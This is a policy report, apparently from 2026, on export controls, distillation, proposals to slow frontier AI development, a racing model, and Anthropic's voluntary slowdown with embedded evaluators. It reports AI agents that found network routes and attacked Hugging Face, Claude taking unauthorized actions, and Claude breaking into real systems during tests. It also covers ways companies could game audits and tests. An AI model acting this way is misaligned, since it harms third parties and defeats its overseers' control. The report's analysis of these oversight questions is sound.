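The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China but leads in AI research and development by only a few months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. These figures are rough, and comparisons of released models leave out the ones that companies keep for internal use, so the true gap could be larger.

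A large national lead in compute may produce only a small lead in AI, partly because the compute is divided among the companies that train models. The AI Futures Project made this point about its "AI 2027" scenario, in which America has five times China's compute but a lead of only three to six months. According to the project's *Why America Wins*, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China could catch up with much less compute overall if it concentrated its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

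Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but that this may make its research only about 1.9 times faster. More compute lets researchers run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Chinese developers have also learned to train models with less compute. DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example, but it is weak evidence that export controls do not matter, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Efficient methods also help any developer who can copy them, and an American company can apply DeepSeek's techniques on many more chips.

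### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from someone else's chips without importing or renting any. The developer asks a strong "teacher" model questions, keeps the useful answers, and trains a "student" model on them. An answer that took a lot of compute to produce can then be reused with little additional compute.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) is a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents. In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them to make 10,750 training examples. They used these to improve Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

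This takes little compute. If each example contained 2,000 tokens, one pass through all of them would need roughly 10^19 FLOP, or about nine hours on a single H100. But Alibaba had already used about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original model, nearly a million times as much. Distillation can add skills to a strong model with little compute, but a developer still has to build that model first, and Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of the teacher's abilities.

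In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Reuters. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models.

American officials had already raised the matter privately at talks in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no specific commitments. This account comes from an American official, and China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters.

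The two sides disagree about how much distillation matters. The American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its own view. If distillation is the main reason, American officials can argue that the chip controls work and that Chinese developers are catching up by other means, while those developers would naturally prefer credit for their own work.

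The documents show that distillation is widespread but not how much it improved China's best models. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the answers from American models. DeepSeek-V3's low training cost came partly from its design, so distillation is very unlikely to be the whole explanation.

American AI companies could check the identity of customers who request large numbers of answers, much as cloud providers check those who rent large clusters. This might reveal an industrial-scale operation, but someone who needed only 5,000 answers could easily hide the requests in ordinary traffic or spread them over several accounts.

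### Buying time or sharpening the race

Supporters argue that the controls help safety because American developers can test their models more carefully, and even slow down, if China is further behind. But the controls don't require them to do either. American companies can buy the most powerful chips without promising any precautions, and OpenAI had plenty of compute when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Under the January rule, a laboratory tests the chip to confirm that it is no more powerful than the seller says, but no one has to test the models that the buyer trains on it.

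The controls also don't reduce competition among American companies. OpenAI may worry less about DeepSeek if DeepSeek has fewer chips, but it still competes with Anthropic and Google. The January rule even gives American customers priority for chips, which helps those companies train models faster.

Parrack thinks the US has room to slow down but warns that its lead is "functionally illusory" if rivals can steal weights or distil models. The diffusion rule at least controlled exports of the most valuable weights, but the November rule removed that control without replacing it.

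China adopted its plan to lead the world in semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the main controls. This weakens critics' argument that the controls make the race worse by pushing China to build its own chip industry. The controls probably strengthened China's determination and gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but Huawei's output suggests that a shortage of chipmaking machines and memory still holds it back.

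The evidence is clearer that the controls have become part of a wider trade conflict. China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. In July 2025, the US dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets. Some former American officials objected to trading security measures for commercial concessions, and to taking a 15% share of H20 sales. If the US will relax the controls in return for large enough concessions, China has a reason to keep pressing it to do so.

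The controls have probably given the United States some extra time, though perhaps only months, and left each company to decide how to use it. They have more clearly encouraged secrecy. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, about a third of China's AI compute consists of smuggled chips, whose owners have good reason to hide them from any future inspector.

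## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

Export controls limit Chinese companies' compute but don't restrict how fast American companies improve their models. In the second half of 2026, people in the United States made several proposals to slow the American companies too. Supporters call this pacing, which means limiting how fast the most capable models improve, without necessarily stopping development. The supporters' main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, which then do the same. If each round went faster than the last, the result could be what forecasters call an intelligence explosion, with AI improving too quickly for its developers or anyone else to control.

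In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht sorts the proposals by what they restrict. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into improving models. Safety gates let a company continue only after it has met a safety standard. Speed limits cap how much progress is allowed at a time. Leicht would combine the three in sequence. He wants good designs ready soon because a frightened government without one might simply shut down one or two companies.

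People can support slowing development without supporting safety standards. Slower progress gives network defenders time to adapt to one model before the next arrives, regardless of what safety measures developers take. It also helps legislators, who may need longer to pass a bill than a company needs to produce a new generation of models.

### Moving compute out of research

Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they look easy to measure and to agree on. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has suggested that Meta might move some of its compute from research to serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed plan. Frontier developers would shift compute away from capabilities research, which makes models more capable, and prove that they had done so. They could keep all their chips and buy more.

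The company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it would also keep the code, the data and a record of any AI agents the job started. For a customer's request, it would record the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trained on the answer.

Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and human reviewers then separate capabilities research from everything else. Any job that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments with new algorithms and running AI agents that help with those experiments. The company lists idle chips separately.

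The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each disclosure would include an estimate of its error rate and describe, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. Larsen and Dean would first add these disclosures to the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then later move them into financial reports or a law with stronger penalties than SB 53's.

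Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this into two tasks. The auditor must confirm that the chips it can see are doing what the company says, and that the company isn't using others that the auditor can't see.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the plan with percentages. A company with one million identical chips would use them as follows.

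| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 640,000 | 190,000 |
| Customer work that the company later trains on | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Other work for customers | 190,000 | 510,000 |
| Safety and other research | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Checking for misuse | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |

Capabilities research falls from 64% of total computing to 19%, or from 66% to 20% if we include the customer work that feeds back into training. About 70% of the freed chips go to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. The company would therefore have much more computing to sell straight away, but its customers would wait longer for better models.

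Compute for extra safety research could come from customers instead of from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options in an economic model. In one version of the model, the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%. Moving customers' compute into safety research early on cuts it to 51% without delaying any new capability, and the best rule that also cuts capabilities research is less than one percentage point better. If that is right, most of the benefit comes from doing more safety research, and little from slowing down.

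But Gan assumes the 75% rather than deriving it, and the result depends on how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge. If solving some problems depends more on time than on chips, slowing down is worth more than the model suggests. Almost anyone would also consider a remaining 51% chance of catastrophe far too high.

### How much time a cap would buy

Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In the example above, the company would have 150,000 chips for this research instead of 660,000. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should use that year to set up something more durable.

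The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on its own model of AI research, which depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that compute grows by about 180% a year, regardless of how fast AI progresses. The second is that AI systems quickly acquire "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

In *AI Takeoff*, LessWrong forum contributor ronbodkin (2026) tested the assumption about taste by splitting taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at large scale, which a company can check fairly quickly. The second is judging whether a better score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, this version of the model predicts AI that can outdo top experts in June 2027. If the second skill improves only a sixth as fast, the date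 moves to February 2029.

One uncertain assumption accounts for that 20-month shift, which is longer than the delay the cap is supposed to produce. The estimates of delay are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. The AI Futures Project also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it is not a neutral judge of how much delay each policy would cause.

A percentage cap also allows more compute for capabilities research as the company buys more chips. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces that compute by a factor of 4.4. If total compute grows by 180% a year, it grows by the same factor in about 17 months. The company would then have as much compute for capabilities research as it had before the cap, though still far less than it would have had without the cap.

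Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests avoiding this problem by capping a company's spending on AI research at 10% of what it was spending on compute at the end of 2026. Because the base is fixed, buying more chips wouldn't raise the limit. But legislators would need to change the figure if they later wanted research to speed up.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

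In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow it down. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than its predecessors. During that period, nobody could use the new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially.

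AI companies have long used models for routine parts of their research, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. With a waiting period, no one has to decide which kinds of automated research are acceptable, because it allows them all after a delay.

The waiting period reverses the usual order of access. In the hypothetical schedule used earlier to compare the federal bills, a company's staff had a new model for 104 days before the public did. Under Amodei's rule, customers could get the model while the company's own researchers waited. The wait would give testers some time to find problems before the model could influence its successors.

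The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of this proposal and of two steps that Anthropic announced for itself on 30 November: an experimental 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Lifland gives these median figures.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
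| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

The figures for the longer wait are based on it starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, so the actual delay would probably be shorter.

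Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.) They found that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days. Their results agree well with Lifland's, but aren't much of an independent check because they share the model's assumptions. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would carry on with the best model that had finished its wait, which would be only slightly worse than the ones still waiting.

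Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The proposed wait would add about four months by this estimate, so it would have to be several times longer, or be combined with other measures, to add a year or two.

A six-week training delay gains two or three days, while a two-week wait gains two to four weeks. One reason for the difference is that the training delay happens once, whereas the estimate for the wait assumes that Anthropic applies it to one model after another. The other is that Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the training delay and find better algorithms to use when training begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

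Lifland calls such a stock of unused research a "software overhang". It could produce a sudden jump in capability once training resumed, and a rival could steal it in the meantime. Slowing the research itself avoids both risks, which is the main argument for capping all compute used for capabilities research and not just postponing large training runs.

Lifland and Dean (2026) argue in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period matters more later, once AI models do most of the research and going without the newest one is like losing the best staff. They slightly prefer caps but would ideally use both.

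### Limits on what a model can do

OpenAI has proposed regulating capability more directly. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one.

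OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A test gives the model a passage one token at a time, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The reciprocals, 2, 4, 8 and 4, multiply to 256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

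Perplexity has advantages as a measure. It is a single number, anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate it quickly, and for years larger training runs lowered it quite predictably. A regulator could keep the test passages secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He added that relying on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success.

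That last criticism is the most serious. Practice can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. A company near the limit would have good reason to shift from training that lowers perplexity to training that produces skilled agents. A limit on perplexity might not have restricted the persistence and teamwork behind the attack on Hugging Face.

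A broader set of tests would be harder to game. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting limits on compute using an index that combines many tests, ideally including some private ones. A company might still deliberately submit a weaker version of its model, so the tests would need to cover models in internal use.

### Safety gates and the trouble with measuring risk

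A safety gate would require a model to be safe enough, whatever its size or test scores. In the version Lifland and colleagues describe, independent assessors would estimate the total risk from a company's activities. The government would set a maximum, such as a 1% risk per month of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. A company above that limit would have to reduce the risk before continuing.

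Even a 1% risk each month is a lot. A company that stayed at the limit for a year would run a total risk of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. Three such companies would together run a risk of about 30%, if their risks were independent. A regulator serious about preventing extinction would want a much lower limit, but assessors would find it even harder to show that a company had met that limit.

Westover objects to gates mainly because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgement, with a great deal of money at stake, and Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, which would falsely reassure the public. Officials might also favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety, since favouritism can be hard to detect in a complicated judgement.

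Gates may also stop a company too late. Westover compares relying on them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. A company that had nearly built a dangerous model would already have the algorithms and data for it, and someone could steal and use them even if the company stopped. Rivals would also find a promise to stop later harder to believe than a slowdown they could already see.

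The best argument for a limit on risk over a cap on compute is that it can reward a company for being careful. Suppose a company could switch to a safer training method that was ten times less efficient. Under a cap, switching would only put it further behind its rivals, but under a risk limit, switching might be what allowed it to continue. Lifland and colleagues therefore call a risk limit their best guess at the ideal regime, if the government can run it well. Westover, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, disagrees with them largely about timing, and wants to develop a science of risk assessment but start slowing down before it is ready.

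A gate could also start with particular safeguards instead of a single number for risk. For instance, before a company tested a model with its protections off, an inspector could check that the agents could not reach the internet or each other. OpenAI's agents found both routes before they attacked Hugging Face. Checking for an open network connection would not require a theory of what the model intends. This kind of gate would still miss dangers that nobody had listed, but companies could begin using it now.

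The think tank IFP proposes a compromise that it calls "if-then". The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research posed severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute into other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. The policy would impose little burden if the dangerous kinds of research never arrived. It would depend on noticing the threshold in time, which Westover doubts would happen.

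### How companies could get around the limits

Each of these measures gives companies a reason to describe their work misleadingly. Under a compute cap, a company would want to label capabilities research as something else. Sometimes the right label would be open to honest disagreement. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and the product.

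The random sample of 30 projects would help detect mislabelled research. If a tenth of the compute that a company called safety research were really capabilities research, each disclosure would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one mislabelled project. If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would be 45%, though repeated disclosures would raise it. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's own description of the project.

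Lifland and colleagues propose another solution to mislabelling. Companies would have to use at least 25% of their compute for safety research and publish all the resulting code and findings, with few exceptions. A company that labelled capabilities research as safety research would therefore have to share it with competitors. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counted as safety research, but publication could also give everyone access to dangerous discoveries, including developers with weaker safeguards.

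A company could also do the work elsewhere by renting unreported chips, paying a start-up to run the experiments, or using another company's public model. It could hide research among customers' requests too. The company promises some customers that it will not store what they type, so an auditor could see from the log how much compute they used but would have no transcript to read.

In a fuller version of the plan on a separate website, Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allowed. The cap would be weaker but still effective, since 21% is less than a third of the original 66%.

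The remaining error would matter more for a ban on large training runs. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips. At the 30% efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, these could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 65 days. An audit accurate enough to slow a company's research overall could therefore still miss the training of a single large model.

Lifland thinks waiting periods require much the same records as a compute cap, although they look simpler to check because they depend on dates. An auditor would still need to know which model ran on every chip. A company could also get around a waiting period by releasing many small updates, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Or it could take research ideas from a new model and pass them to an older one, unless the law also restricted use of the new model's output.

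On 8 December, the Californian state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would combine a compute cap with a waiting period, both starting in April 2027. The bill does not yet specify the percentage for the cap or the number of days for the wait. During the wait, a company could sell a new model but could not use it or its output to significantly improve frontier AI. The bill mainly covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, so a company could not avoid it by having no revenue, as it can under SB 53.

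Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) they found a large loophole. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Better algorithms have made smaller models so capable that a company could do much of its research with a new model below that threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was already below it in 2024.

The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its computing, so a company with several types of chip could pick whichever method makes its research share look smallest. It does not require independent checks of the disclosures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. By the AI Futures Project's own forecast, AI would probably have automated AI research before then, so the checks would come too late to help the bill slow that automation.

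Under safety gates, a company that expects a bad test result to stop its work has a reason to skip the test or run an easier one. Westover adds that companies might release fewer models, so the public would know less about what the latest ones can do. A compute cap avoids this problem because a company would have the same research budget whether or not it found a danger.

### The China objection

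The most common objection to slowing American companies is that China would catch up. By the estimates described earlier, the American lead in AI research is only a few months, perhaps as many as nine. A cap that delayed American progress by a year would eliminate that lead if Chinese companies kept up their current pace.

Parrack replies that the advantage worth protecting is America's roughly nine-to-one lead in compute, not the few months. If China had one unit of compute and spent half of it on research, the United States could match that research with half a unit of its nine. That would leave it 8.5 units for running AI, 17 times as much as China would have left. Parrack thinks this would provide far more AI workers for the economy and several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

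Slowing down may also delay progress less than it seems. Going at full speed has caused failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, which Parrack says have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. By October, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these problems. But companies already have a financial reason to avoid such setbacks, so this argument supports taking more care better than it supports a legal limit on research.

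The nine-to-one figure has a more serious weakness as a reply, because no American company controls all nine units. By Parrack's figures, a leading American company has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Suppose the Chinese company has one unit and, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example, uses 66% of it for capabilities research. An American company under a 15% cap would use 15% of its 3.5 units, or about 0.53. The Chinese company would have about a quarter more compute for capabilities research than the American one.

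At a 20% cap, the American company would have 0.7 units and stay slightly ahead of its Chinese counterpart. It would need a cap of about 38% to have twice its counterpart's research compute, a margin that Parrack mentions. Parrack's figures therefore support a moderate slowdown better than the one that Larsen and Dean estimate would gain a year. If China combined the chips of several companies in one project, even a moderate cap could leave each American company behind.

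The figures are also uncertain, and Epoch AI's estimates of where new chips have gone since 2022 suggest a ratio closer to seven to one. The advantage depends on export controls continuing to work despite smuggling. Having nine times as many AI defenders would also be less reassuring if a rival's attackers ran on better models.

Other considerations support Parrack's position. Lifland and colleagues point out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and might steal American algorithms. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, which is unsettled.

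Parrack also argues that companies could use the time to protect their models from foreign spies. A compute cap would not make them do that, so legislators would have to require it separately.

Lifland wants a much longer slowdown but accepts that the United States cannot manage one alone. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so a domestic slowdown should mainly provide time to negotiate with China.

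## Anthropic's decision to slow down alone

American legislators had passed none of these limits by early December 2026, but companies can also slow down voluntarily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took several steps in that direction during the autumn. If a company can stay competitive while being more careful than its rivals, governments have less reason to interfere with the incentives of AI developers. But voluntary caution, even when sincere, will be rare or brief if it puts companies at a competitive disadvantage.

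Anthropic took its first step towards slowing down after accidents of its own. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company revealed around the start of September that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents behind the pause, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before going back. OpenAI had already disclosed a training pause.

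Later that month Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of employees. On 30 November he announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

### Why slow down now

Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that recursive self-improvement has begun and has made AI advance much faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He thinks every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own.

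These reasons would matter little if companies had no use for the extra time. Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, because models could not yet deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying the risks then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study.

Amodei uses a separate theory, the "race to the top", to explain why Anthropic should go first. According to this theory, which predates the crisis, when one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, market pressure makes others adopt it. The most concrete example is recruitment. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more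 interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

Some practices have spread in this way. Anthropic published the first company policy linking safeguards to dangerous capabilities in September 2023. By February 2025, METR had listed similar policies from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and others. But governments had also asked for such policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so recruits and customers weren't the only cause. Writing a policy also costs little. The theory is much less convincing for expensive steps, such as holding back a model that customers would pay for.

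### A model of the opposite race

The standard account of why competition makes developers careless is a short mathematical paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

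score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, while if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with e and µ both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.8 without knowing their own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth nothing, so this adds 0.008 to the team's expected value. But the team wins half the time, and the cut makes disaster 0.01 more likely when it does, which lowers the expected value by 0.005. Both teams therefore have an incentive to cut safety.

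Cutting stops paying at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the cost are both 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is now 50%. Each team expects a value of 0.25 from the race, compared with 0.4 if both had stayed at 0.8. For n teams, the equilibrium level is

s = µ / (e × n)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1.

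The result depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. Suppose everyone knows that one team has a capability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. With e at 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without risking the race is 0.3, the size of its lead, because above that the second team could win by dropping all precautions. The average lead between two such teams is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk.

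The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Danger rises with enmity between teams and usually with the number of teams. But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the level of enmity.

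The percentages aren't forecasts, and a few assumptions produce most of the danger. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down. It also assumes that only the first AI matters, so a team that comes second benefits only if it wishes the winner well, and that teams choose once and cannot make binding promises. Amodei's theory in effect contradicts the first assumption. If careful companies attract better researchers, s raises c, and caution may slow a team only slightly or even speed it up. The model also understates the danger in one respect, by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when no one had won the race, and a careful leader could not have prevented it.

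### What one careful team could change

Armstrong and colleagues look for the point where no team wants to change course, but their assumptions can also be used to calculate what happens if one team commits to complete safety. In the two-team example with no knowledge of capabilities, if one team sets its safety level at 1 and the other stays at 0.5, the less careful team wins seven times out of eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%.

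But the other team now has less need to cut corners because its opponent is slower. Its best reply is to raise its own safety level to about 0.82, which lowers the chance of disaster to about 12%. The careful team now wins a third of the time instead of half, but its expected value still rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its victories are always safe.

So even in a model built to explain a race to the bottom, one team's caution can reduce the danger somewhat, even if it attracts no recruits or customers. This depends on the rival believing the promise and on there being few rivals. In a five-team race with enmity at 1, one team dropping out altogether would reduce the danger only from 80% to 75%.

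### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies suggest that they expect their caution to depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

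In early 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised to delay models that could pose catastrophic risks. Under the new version, the company would hold back such a model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to an Axios report cited in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's carelessness, while Anthropic's depends on a rival's progress, so even a responsible competitor could release Anthropic from its promise just by catching up. That is very close to the race model's equilibrium when everyone knows everyone's capability, in which the leader is exactly as careful as its lead allows. OpenAI's conditions look stricter, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

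A reasonable defence of these clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, withholding it protects few people and removes a careful company from the market. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defends the changes to Anthropic's policy as necessary flexibility. But flexibility makes the promise less credible, and in the two-team example the other team slows down only because it trusts the promise.

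In the first days after 30 November, it was too soon to tell whether rivals would follow. OpenAI proposed that day that all the leading companies share capability limits, and Anthropic replied by publishing its own perplexity figures. The proposal was consistent with OpenAI's position in June. The day before Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause development, OpenAI published a report arguing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The use of embedded evaluators spread faster. Within about ten weeks of Anthropic's commitment, companies had signed the White House Accord, which promises outside evaluation, and OpenAI had made its own agreements with evaluators. OpenAI was also under pressure over Hugging Face, so Anthropic's example may have had little to do with those agreements.

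### What companies conceal

A company has good commercial reasons to hide its progress, since rivals can copy a method once they know it works. It hides accidents because they alarm customers and regulators and invite lawsuits. In the race model, secrecy about capability makes everyone safer, which conflicts with the case for transparency. But the model doesn't cover secrecy about precautions, and a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

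Embedded evaluators are meant to get around this by seeing both the methods and the precautions, then telling the public about the precautions. Under terms announced on 15 October in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools, with about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

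OpenAI announced its terms in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay is a serious weakness if the report concerns a model that staff already use.

Preparing for inspection has already uncovered one break-in by Claude. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August, while staff were gathering transcripts to give METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.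 Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. Because Anthropic hadn't known about the January break-in, a duty to report incidents would not have helped.

### METR's reviews

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report came out five days after the new terms but was done under older, weaker ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

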